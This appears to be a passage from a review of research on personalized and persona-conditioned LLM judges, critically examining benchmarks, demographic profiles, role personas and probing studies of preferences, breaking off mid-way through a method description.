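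Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models using two methods, Elo and Bradley-Terry. Elo, which comes from chess, gives every model the same starting rating and moves it up or down by at most 32 points after each comparison. With Elo, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43. With Bradley-Terry it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users, and suggest that Elo hides personal differences by smoothing them out.

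Small samples could produce much of this pattern. Users asked 59 different questions on average, and with 20 models, a typical user saw each model about six times. If everyone had the same taste, and one model won 60% of its comparisons while another won 40%, the weaker model would still have at least as many wins as the stronger one about a third of the time after six comparisons each. Bradley-Terry is especially unstable with so little data, because a model that won its only comparison can receive an extreme score. The study's confidence intervals are for the average across the 115 users and don't include the noise in each person's ranking.

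People also ask about different things, so a programmer and a novelist could rank models differently while agreeing about every pair of answers. Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models separately on each half would give a better idea of how much of the difference between users is taste. If a user's two rankings agree no better with each other than with the overall ranking, the votes contain no evidence of a personal preference.

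Gârbacea and colleagues found some predictable variation. A model given the topics and writing style of a user's questions predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ranking did. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the model's design based on its performance on those same users.

### A benchmark built from personal criteria

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the differences in general quality that had made PRISM easy. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different person, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. The source dataset, LaMP-QA, lists the points each person wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed those points and another that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark counts the first answer as preferred.

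Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and rated each from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the personal criteria, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. When annotators found fault with an answer, the researchers had it rewritten using the annotators' comments. These rewrites affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second.

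The preferred and rejected answers were close in general quality but not equal. On helpfulness, the preferred answers about society averaged 4.97 and the rejected ones 4.30. More importantly, the people who asked the questions never chose between the two answers. The labels record which answer follows a list of criteria, and a person might still prefer the other one for its length or tone.

The best score was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions. It scored about 72% on the arts and 76% on society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. Gemini also wrote both answers in every pair, which may have helped it recognise how its own answers avoid a criterion.

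For the main results, the judges saw only a question and two answers, without the person's profile, so none of those scores measures how well a judge uses one. A score of 76% shows how often a judge's default choice matched the personal criteria, as it does for Tomas. Ma and colleagues attribute the judges' success to overlap between what individuals want and what most people consider good advice. In one example, a person with a problem at work wanted help talking to a supervisor, which a sensible general answer would include anyway.

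Style may explain some of the success too. A simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used 150 common function words identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. On the arts questions, nine of the 17 general-purpose judges did worse than the classifier, though the comparison slightly favors the classifier because it had trained on other pairs from the benchmark. But rewriting all the answers in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points, which suggests that these models were responding mainly to content.

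### When the judge receives the profile

Ma and colleagues then gave the judges a profile made up of the person's ten most relevant earlier posts, and accuracy generally fell. They attribute this to training, since most reward models were trained on questions and answers without personal histories. The posts also describe earlier needs, and a judge has to work out what those needs imply for a new question.

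The researchers trained a separate model to read the posts and the new question and write down the criteria the person probably had. Judges that received these guesses recovered the lost accuracy and often scored higher than they had without a profile. When Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

Gemini scored almost perfectly when it was given clear criteria, so the difficulty lies in inferring what someone wants from their history. The score doesn't show how well a judge could predict real choices, though. Gemini had written the answers from the same criteria that were in the prompt, so the test was close to checking whether it had followed its own instructions.

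Training reward models to use a profile gave mixed results. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of training method and subject with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only five with a 3-billion-parameter one.

A benchmark is more useful if its scores predict how well reward models work in practice. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models, using each to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to train that model. Another LLM judge scored the results against the personal criteria. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models correlated with their ranking by results at 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for training. The correlations for two earlier personalized benchmarks were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the model that scored lowest on the benchmark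 came second in both practical tests. The study is therefore weak evidence for choosing a reward model by its score on this benchmark.

### Examples of a person's own judgments

A profile can also consist of earlier verdicts. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 professional annotators. Each annotator compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either answer or "neutral". The labels are first-person in that the judge had to predict each annotator's own verdict, but the annotators judged which answer was more helpful or harmless, not which they would want for themselves.

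The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and mouse movements during the task. Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of the session and explained each decision aloud. Four language models then predicted the annotator's verdicts on 60 new pairs after seeing one, two, four or eight examples from the other 40. Each example included the annotator's verdict, either alone or with the explanation, the interface records or both.

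| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past verdicts and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Guessing at random among the three options would be right 33% of the time. Adding reasons to past verdicts raised accuracy by 1.6 points for harmlessness and 3.6 points for helpfulness, but only the gain for helpfulness was statistically significant. Data on clicks and scrolling made predictions worse, at least in the raw form the researchers supplied. Giving the model more examples helped, up to about four.

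The best set-up used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons. It raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. He and colleagues tried 64 set-ups on each task, so the largest gain is probably partly due to luck. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 gains on harmlessness were significant, and none on helpfulness.

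To check that the gain depended on whose examples were used, the researchers replaced each annotator's examples with someone else's. Accuracy fell by about three points for harmlessness and four for helpfulness. On harmlessness, a person's own examples gave no advantage when there was only one, but a four-point advantage when there were eight, as one would expect if the judge was learning about the individual.

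The much simpler method of always predicting each annotator's most frequent verdict did about as well as the average language-model set-up. It would be right about 50% of the time for harmlessness and 47% for helpfulness, while the language models averaged 48% and 51% across all 64 set-ups. Neither difference was significant. The best set-up beat the simple method by roughly eight or nine points, but it was picked out only after the results were known.

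The "neutral" option may partly explain why such a crude method works. Annotators chose it in 44% of the harmlessness comparisons, while the judges without examples did so in at most about 2%. A judge that never chose "neutral" could be right at most 56% of the time on that task. Some of the gain from examples may therefore come from learning that a person often declines to choose, which is accurate information about the person but doesn't show which answers they like. Dong and colleagues had also found that judges rarely declared a tie when the prompt allowed one.

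### Who remained hard to predict

Averaged over all the set-ups, accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. People who often answered "neutral" were much harder to predict on that task (correlation −0.89), but the link was weak on harmlessness. People who often disagreed with the other annotators were harder to predict on both tasks. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the tendency to answer "neutral" carried over from one to the other, but predictability did not.

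Cases in which someone disagreed with the majority are the most informative, because a judge cannot get them right by knowing what most people think. They made up 20% of the harmlessness cases and 23% of the helpfulness cases, and the models gave the person's exact verdict in 37% and 36% of them, respectively. A predictor of the majority view would score zero on these cases, as He and colleagues point out, but random guessing would score 33%.

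Two further results suggest that the models had picked up real information about the person's preferences. The models departed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the person did too. When both departed from it, their verdicts matched about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Nobody knows how high these scores could go, since the annotators never judged the same pair twice.

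### Facts that should not affect the verdict

A judge can ignore what it knows about a person, but it can also use too much of it. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) showed three human annotators and five language models a question and a fact about the user, and asked whether the fact should affect the answer. Each annotator said yes about 20% of the time, while the models said yes 40% to 60% of the time. The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did.

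Before training on the human annotators' labels, for instance, a Qwen model judged that a user's creativity should change the explanation of a mode and a scale in music theory. After training, it judged that the definition would stay the same. Its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.64.

Some of the supposed facts were doubtful to begin with. Zhang, Liu and August had a model extract them from real conversations, and it tended to infer a lasting trait from a single request, such as that a user was learning French because they had asked for one translation. Conversations written for research produced fewer such errors, so benchmarks built on those conversations may underestimate the problem.

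The researchers next compared ordinary answers with ones tailored to facts the annotators had judged relevant. The annotators rated 54.6% of the tailored answers no better than the ordinary ones. LLM judges gave tailored answers higher ratings, and the correlation between their ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

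Those correlations look less poor when compared with the agreement between the annotators, which was only 0.325. Averaging the three annotators' ratings removes some of the noise, and if their errors are independent, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with the average. The best LLM judge reached about half that. All three annotators were also outsiders rather than the users themselves.

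The judges' own preferences contributed to the mismatch. Several openly available models rated answers higher when they explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made little difference to the human annotators, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated answers containing them lower. Among the five models, those that mentioned facts more often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions more as judges. A judge may therefore rate an answer higher for sounding personal when the person it addresses would notice no improvement.

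### Which information helps

Comparing results across these studies is risky because the people, tasks and judges all differ. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave the same judges different kinds of information about the same people. It used a version of PRISM that other researchers had filtered to keep difficult comparisons where personal taste was likely to matter.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
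|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Demographics | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Past choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| A general persona written from past choices | 54.7% | 58.2% |
| A persona and scoring criteria written for the question | 58.3% | 61.6% |

Without information about the person, the judges did little better than guessing. Demographics added at most one point, which is within the margin of error, while past choices added three to four points. The judges improved most when they first used the person's past choices and stated preferences to write criteria for the question, then applied those criteria. Personalized RewardBench also reports a benefit from guessed criteria.

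Self-descriptions improved accuracy only slightly. In a smaller test on PRISM with OpenAI's o3, a paragraph in the person's own words raised accuracy from 62.4% to 63.2%, and the person's instructions for how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. In the published examples, people value honesty, respect and factual accuracy. Most people want these, so knowing that someone does is little help in predicting which of two honest and respectful answers they will prefer. Combining the instructions with an inferred persona and the person's own weights for qualities such as fluency and creativity raised accuracy to 66.2%.

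Other people's choices can be more useful than a description of the person. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled choices, with no information about the individual. It was right 63.3% of the time on the filtered PRISM data, more often than any prompted Llama judge in the table. The model they trained to use personal information reached 65.3%, or 68.1% after combining many scores per answer. Personal information therefore added two to five points over pooled choices alone. The person's own record still mattered, because accuracy fell to 57.7% when the model relied only on the preferences of eight similar users.

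A record of which answers Ines chose would be more useful for predicting her preferences than her age and occupation. Her reasons would probably help too, but they would take time to collect. The annotators in He and colleagues' study spent about a minute on each judgment and another five explaining it, and nobody tested whether a one-sentence reason would work as well.

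## Judging as a member of a group or in a role

A prediction about one person, such as Ines, can be checked against her own choice. Night-shift nurses don't all choose the same thing, so a judge that represents them as a group has to match the share of them that chooses each option.

Knowing someone's group is also a weak clue to what that person thinks. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites regressions by Hu and Collier that used the kinds of attributes personas contain, such as demographics, to predict how people would label texts. The attributes usually explained less than 10% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Explaining 10% of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 5%, because the square root of 0.9 is 0.95. Two groups can still have different average views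 when most of their members' views overlap.

### Scoring a judge against a whole group

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether giving a model a demographic profile brings its judgements closer to those of people in that group. They used 43,402 five-point ratings from 971 people, who had judged how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were or how polite work emails were. The raters had also stated their gender, age, race and education.

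The researchers had 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, judge the same 7,210 texts. The prompt either contained no profile or assigned the model one or two traits, such as being White and aged 35 to 39. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the five answer letters, and treated those probabilities as its prediction of how the group's ratings would be spread.

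They compared each prediction with the group's real ratings using the Earth Mover's Distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Lutz and colleagues used for survey answers. On a five-point scale, it is the sum of the gaps between running totals:

EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|.

P₁ is the predicted share of ratings at the first point, P₂ the share at the first two points combined, and so on. Q₁ to Q₄ are the same totals for the real ratings. The largest possible distance is 4, when all the predicted ratings are at one end of the scale and all the real ones at the other. The similarity score is therefore

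s = 1 − EMD / 4,

which runs from 0 to 1.

In one published example, four men and four women rated a comment mocking politicians over laws about women's bodies. The table shows their ratings as shares, followed by Llama 3.1 70B's predictions. The mean counts "not offensive at all" as 0 and "very offensive" as 1.

| | Not at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
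| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Model, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Model, man profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Model, woman profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The men and women have the same mean, but the men all chose the middle of the scale and the women were split between its ends. A judge scored only on the mean would not need to tell the two groups apart, but their running totals differ. The running totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1 for the men, and 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99 for the model with the man profile. The next table gives the gaps for each comparison.

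| Comparison | Gaps between running totals | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, against men | 0.00, 0.43, 0.53, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Man profile, against men | 0.12, 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| No profile, against women | 0.50, 0.43, 0.28, 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.64 |
| Woman profile, against women | 0.34, 0.47, 0.24, 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Both profiles raised the similarity, the man profile by a lot and the woman profile slightly. But the woman profile made the predicted mean less accurate. It moved the mean from 0.62 to 0.05, well past the women's actual 0.375, so the error grew from about 0.24 to 0.33. Whether a profile helps can therefore depend on whether the target is the group's average or its spread.

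Most comparisons in the study had fewer than four raters per group. Each rating counts towards ten kinds of profile (four with one attribute and six with two), so ratings are used about 434,000 times across some 268,000 pairs of text and group. The average "group distribution" therefore rests on about 1.6 people. If only one person from a group rated a text, a model gets the best expected score by confidently predicting the group's median rating, even if the group is divided. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons by equalising the number of raters, and by testing only whether the model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. Both checks help, but neither can recover a spread of opinion from one or two ratings.

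### Whose ratings the judges matched

When given no profile, the models matched White raters better than Black raters. The average gap was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about 36% of the ratings by one point on the scale. Averaged over the three tasks, every model also matched raters with a college degree best. The raters' gender made almost no difference.

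These defaults vary more than the averages show. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to college graduates on politeness, but nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less on offensiveness. The gap between White and Black raters was also smaller on offensiveness, at 0.023.

Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models. It helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and made five worse. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but did not benefit more from profiles. Without profiles, the instruction-tuned models led the base models by 0.077. Profiles improved the base models by an average of only 0.014, so their better response to profiles is a poor reason to use a base model as a judge.

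Among the instruction-tuned models, the average effect was small, but its direction differed between groups. Profiles brought verdicts closer to those of White raters, men, college graduates and people with a high-school education. They moved verdicts away from those of Asian raters, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters, whose similarity score fell by 0.033. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority ones, though the education results do not fit this well.

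Profiles lowered similarity mainly on offensiveness ratings, where a Black profile reduced it by 0.074 and a profile of a Black woman by 0.087. No minority profile lowered similarity on politeness ratings.

### Why a profile can move a verdict the wrong way

A faithful profile should shift a judge's ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from the average rater's. The table compares the shift with this difference for instruction-tuned models, both on the same scale from 0 to 1.

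| Task and group | Group's difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, by about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. Judges given a Black rater's profile exaggerated this difference by about half. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, yet a woman's profile made the judges rate comments as noticeably more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile activates a stereotype about how sensitive a group is.

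The result for women is better evidence for that conclusion, because a fall in similarity alone does not show that a profile was misapplied. Suppose a judge rates every comment 0.10 higher than the average person does. Black raters are 0.052 above the average, so the judge's ratings are only 0.048 too high for them. Applying the profile accurately would add 0.052 and increase that error to 0.10. The judge would score worse despite representing the group difference correctly, because its general error had happened to bring it close to the Black raters.

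General errors of this kind seem to explain many of the gains and losses. On offensiveness, profiles that raised a judge's ratings more also reduced its similarity more (correlation −0.93). On politeness, the judges' ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 where people averaged 0.58. Most profiles raised the ratings and so improved them, but only five of 11 moved them in the direction the group actually differed. A developer who saw only the improvement might wrongly conclude that the judge had learned the group's point of view.

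Profiles helped every group in the base versions of the same models, which suggests that instruction-tuning is a source of the uneven effects. The comparison does not show which part of that training is responsible. The prompt format also differed, since only the instruction-tuned models used a chat template.

### When a model can estimate a group's average

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a more favourable case for models. They study estimates of the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. People also have to guess this share, even for their own group, so the researchers compare people's estimates with those of models.

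The study used 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women and 54 men, but only 15 non-binary people, rated each comment for themselves. The share of each group that found a comment toxic served as the correct answer. Other people and the models estimated that share without seeing the ratings.

The error of an average of k estimates has three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

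The bias is the average error across estimators. V is the variance of a single estimate around that bias, and γ is the correlation between different estimators' errors. Asking more people reduces only the last term. A model may have a bias, but its estimates vary little from run to run, so it has an advantage over people when k, the number of people asked, is small.

A single estimate from each of three GPT models of how many people in a group would find a comment toxic was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate the number, and they were less accurate about groups they did not belong to, especially when women predicted men's ratings.

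One model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is a modest standard because an average of so few ratings is imprecise. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no answer estimates that share with a mean squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging three to five such answers still leaves a typical error of 22 to 28 percentage points, so a model could be that far off and still do as well as such a small group.

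The advantage also had limits. On a second dataset, of conversations rated for safety, GPT-OSS 120B's error grew as the group became narrower, for example from college graduates to Black women with college degrees, and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most models at estimating how men's and non-binary people's reactions to each comment differed. A model can estimate both groups' reactions fairly well by predicting a reaction that most people share, but this cannot capture the difference between them.

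Turning on reasoning often made the models' estimates worse. The reasoning transcripts suggest that the models shifted from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. A judge of preferences would make the equivalent mistake if it worked out which training plan is better when asked how many nurses would choose each one.

### How both accounts can be right

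Amin and colleagues show that a model can estimate an average better than a few people can. Occhipinti and colleagues show that giving a model a demographic profile can move its predicted distribution further from the group's. These findings concern different targets and different comparisons. The example of the four women shows how much a judge's accuracy on the mean can differ from its accuracy on the distribution.

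The questions also differed. Amin and colleagues asked what percentage of a group would object, which prompts the model to consider disagreement and state a number. Occhipinti and colleagues told the model to answer as one member of the group and used the probabilities it assigned to each option as the distribution. Instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate those probabilities on one or two options. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B gave more than 99.9% of the probability to a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, but its distributions were further from people's than random answers were.

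Giving a model several personas does not necessarily restore the disagreement found among people. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 13B label tweets about Brexit as each of six personas. The six people who originally labelled the tweets had an agreement of 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The personas' agreement was between 0.58 and 0.81, even though the higher temperature settings should have made their answers more varied. The model is old, but the result illustrates how different persona descriptions can produce similar labels.

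Models can also badly misjudge a group's average, so the difference between averages and distributions does not explain every failure. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used offensiveness and politeness ratings from one of the collections that Occhipinti and colleagues drew on. They estimated the average rating each age group gave to a whole set of texts. On offensiveness, GPT-5.2 with a persona was off by more than 19 percentage points on average, and by 28 for people aged 50 and over. Random errors on individual texts would largely cancel in such an average, so these errors reflect a persistent bias. On politeness, the same model was off by only about 7 points with no persona or examples.

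A small number of human ratings corrected most of the offensiveness error. The model rates every text, and people rate a sample. If the model's average is 3.0, and people rate the sampled texts 0.8 lower than the model does, the corrected estimate is 2.2. This method reduced the average error to 3.9 points. Sampling more people from the groups that the model represented worst slightly reduced the error for those aged 50 and over, from 5.6 to 5.2 points, but raised the average error across the age groups to 6.0. A developer who needs a group's average can therefore combine a model's ratings with a few dozen first-person ratings.

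### Which attributes help, and for which questions

Fröhling and colleagues found that personas helped most on questions people disagree about. They had six Llama and Qwen models predict each respondent's answers to 20 questions per survey, using four surveys from the United States and Germany. Half the questions were among those with the most varied answers and half among those with the least varied. Each persona contained five of the respondent's other survey answers.

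The models came closer to the real distribution of answers without personas on questions with little disagreement, and with personas on contested questions. If 95% of people answer yes, a model that always says yes is nearly right, so a persona can do little except make it less accurate. If people are evenly split, the same model is badly wrong, and differences between personas can supply some of the missing variety.

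Personas improved the match on average with each of the six methods the researchers used to choose the five attributes. The best methods used statistics to find which survey answers were most closely related to the target question. Asking a language model to choose the attributes worked less well, and smaller models often chose different ones from run to run.

The personas here could include attitudes and behaviour related to the question, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues used fixed demographic categories. Someone's views on police funding predict their answer to a question about crime better than their age does. This difference may explain why profiles did most harm on offensiveness in the earlier study, even though people disagree about that too. The statistical methods need data from people who have already answered the target question or a similar one, which limits where they can be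 used.

The survey results also do not show that the models predicted each person's answer correctly, because the researchers compared only the total distributions. If the models had swapped Ines's and Tomas's answers, the score would have been the same.

### Search assessors

Unlike a demographic group, a role usually comes with a standard for doing the job well. A search assessor, for example, should decide whether a document answers a query, regardless of the assessor's background. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested how much a persona changes such decisions.

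Six models graded documents for 140 queries from two search benchmarks, first using a standard prompt with no added persona and then using eight personas. Some personas suited the query or its subject, one checked evidence, and one was a professional search rater. Others were deliberately unsuitable, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for a query about whether teachers should tell parents about state tests.

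Personas left most grades close to those from the standard prompt and did not reliably bring them closer to human grades. GPT-4o agreed with the human assessors less often under every persona. The best result was for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose agreement with the assessors improved on 74% of the queries in one benchmark. Its persona was chosen to be irrelevant to the query, so the improvement cannot have come from expertise. The same type of persona helped on only 52% of queries in the other benchmark.

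Developers mainly use these grades to rank search systems, so the researchers also compared the resulting rankings with those from human grades. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, tau was 0.902 with the standard prompt and 0.627 with the evidence-checking persona. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the same order would have fallen from about 95% to 81%. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the two models with 70 billion parameters or more, tau stayed above 0.85 under every persona.

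A persona can change many grades without changing a ranking if it makes the judge stricter with every document. Likewise, a persona that lowers the scores of both training plans by one point would not change which one wins. A change in scores is therefore weak evidence that a judge has adopted someone's preferences unless it also changes how the answers compare.

### Simulated jurors

Jurors bring their own outlook, but they also have to apply the law to evidence. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and 12 juror profiles, which ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and a practising lawyer reviewed the cases. Each juror judged two versions of the defendant, each with and without a courtroom statement. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although this design would produce 960 per case,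 or 480,000 in total.

An expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime). Conservative jurors gave the harshest verdicts, followed by neutral and then liberal jurors. A statement also tended to help a defendant more when the juror's ideology matched the defendant's background. Wu notes that studies of human juries have found similar patterns.

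The profiles may have made the ideological pattern almost inevitable. One published example gave a liberal juror a numerical score for political leaning and described the juror as likely to emphasise defendants' rights, so a model that is lenient after reading it may just be following the description. No real jurors judged these cases, so the study cannot show whether the gap between simulated conservative and liberal jurors is the right size. Occhipinti and colleagues' results for Black raters show that a model can get the direction of a difference right and still exaggerate it.

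The results depended on the model as well as the juror. A defendant's statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, the statement reduced severity by 0.55 points with Gemini 3 Flash and increased it by 0.59 with Qwen3. A lawyer who tested a statement on simulated jurors could therefore get opposite results from two models given identical juror profiles. Some of the individual changes may be noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.2 where possible.

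### Clinical roles

In medicine, developers often give a model a professional persona, hoping to get expert judgment. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested this with five medical models on 1,466 emergency cases of suspected stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack, and on 201 routine cases. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

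Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases, but often lowered it by about 10 points on the routine cases. The personas also made models recommend emergency care more often, in one instance by 21 points. That change alone would improve accuracy in a group where most patients need emergency care and reduce it in a group where most do not, even if the model became no better at telling which patients need it. The result resembles the politeness ratings, where a general shift looked like an improvement because the judges had started too low.

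Adding a style to the role had unpredictable effects. One 72-billion-parameter model recommended emergency care slightly more often as a "cautious" emergency physician than as a "bold" one (72% against 69%), but MedGemma 27B recommended it slightly less often (85% against 87%). Neither word specifies which risk to avoid. Caution could mean sending more patients to hospital or avoiding unnecessary treatment.

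Three clinicians also compared answers written with and without medical personas. Abdullahi and colleagues chose the comparisons so that their LLM judges had unanimously preferred the medical persona's answer in half and the non-medical one in the other half. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical persona's answer on safety 77.5% of the time. Abdullahi and colleagues treat this as support for the LLM judges, but if the comparisons behind these confident answers were also evenly split, the clinicians agreed with the judges on at most 72.5% of them. The clinicians had little confidence in nearly all their verdicts on the quality of the models' reasoning, so those verdicts are a poor test of the judges.

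None of this shows what a nurse would want to read. Giving a model an emergency-nurse persona may change how it assesses chest pain, but Ines's taste in training plans is not part of her professional role.

### How the wording changes the result

Lutz and colleagues compared nine ways of writing a persona. They combined the three formats mentioned earlier (direct, third-person and interview) with three ways of conveying race and gender: plain descriptions, labelled categories, and surnames with titles.

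The interview format generally brought survey answers closer to those of real people. When the prompt stated race and gender explicitly, the format reduced the average distance for OLMo 2 7B, the best of the five models, from about 0.14 to 0.12. Interviews and surnames also produced fewer stereotyped self-descriptions. When told to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. In the interview format, it wrote all of them in English, but the format did not solve the problem for Llama 3.1 8B.

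Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their experiment with an interview prompt and found the opposite for instruction-tuned models. Profiles became less helpful by 0.020 on average, and their effect was negative for all 16 groups. The prompt's wording hardly mattered for base models.

The two results may be compatible. Lutz and colleagues compared persona prompts with one another, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared each prompt with the same template without the profile. If an interview template improved a model's ratings even without a profile, the final ratings could be better even though the profile contributed less. The tasks also differed, with one study using survey questions and the other using ratings of texts. A developer who wants the most accurate verdicts can compare the final scores, but a researcher who wants to know whether the profile had any effect needs the version without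 it.

Surnames have drawbacks as well. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to belong to people in France, and invented a history enthusiast from Paris. Fröhling and colleagues also cite a study in which stating attributes worked better than leaving the model to infer them from names.

Extra detail can reduce accuracy even when it is true. In another study that Fröhling and colleagues cite, adding irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour reduced accuracy on factual tasks by up to 30 percentage points. Persona sparsity is therefore a reason to add facts that bear on the choice, such as which answers Ines picked before, but not unrelated facts about her.

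## What a persona changes inside the model

A persona prompt may change a model's verdicts in two ways. It may replace the default preferences with a separate set, or it may redirect a shared mechanism for rating options so that different options rate highly. Both would produce the same choices, so behaviour alone cannot tell them apart. If personas share a mechanism, a developer could measure it once in the default model and then use the same measurement to check what the model favours when it plays a persona such as Ines.

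### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each list contains 5,376 numbers.

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers record activations for many examples, fit the weights so that the sum predicts something they already know, such as whether a statement is true, then test the probe on new examples. The weights also define a direction, a pattern of changes to the activations that raises the probe's score. *Steering* adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs. If the output changes, the direction can influence it.

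*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims: a judge's activations contain some information, changing those activations changes the verdict, and the judge used the information to reach its verdict. Probes can support the first claim and steering can support the second, but neither establishes the third.

A judge's activations can contain information about the better answer that its verdicts don't reflect. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time on average, while probes trained on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6% of the time. Much of the probes' accuracy came from length, since always picking the shorter answer would match 79.9% of the labels. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still matched 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on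 shuffled labels. On a benchmark where length did not predict the labels, the probes had almost no advantage.

### From task choices to a probe

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used probes to study personas in Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The method has five steps:

1. Show the model two tasks and have it choose one to complete. The tasks include real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The default assistant has no persona prompt.
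2. Fit a score, or *utility*, μ to each task, so that P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B)). Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula works much like Bradley-Terry, and a difference of 1 means an 84% chance of choosing A.
3. Give the model each task by itself, and record the activations where the user's message ends and the reply begins.
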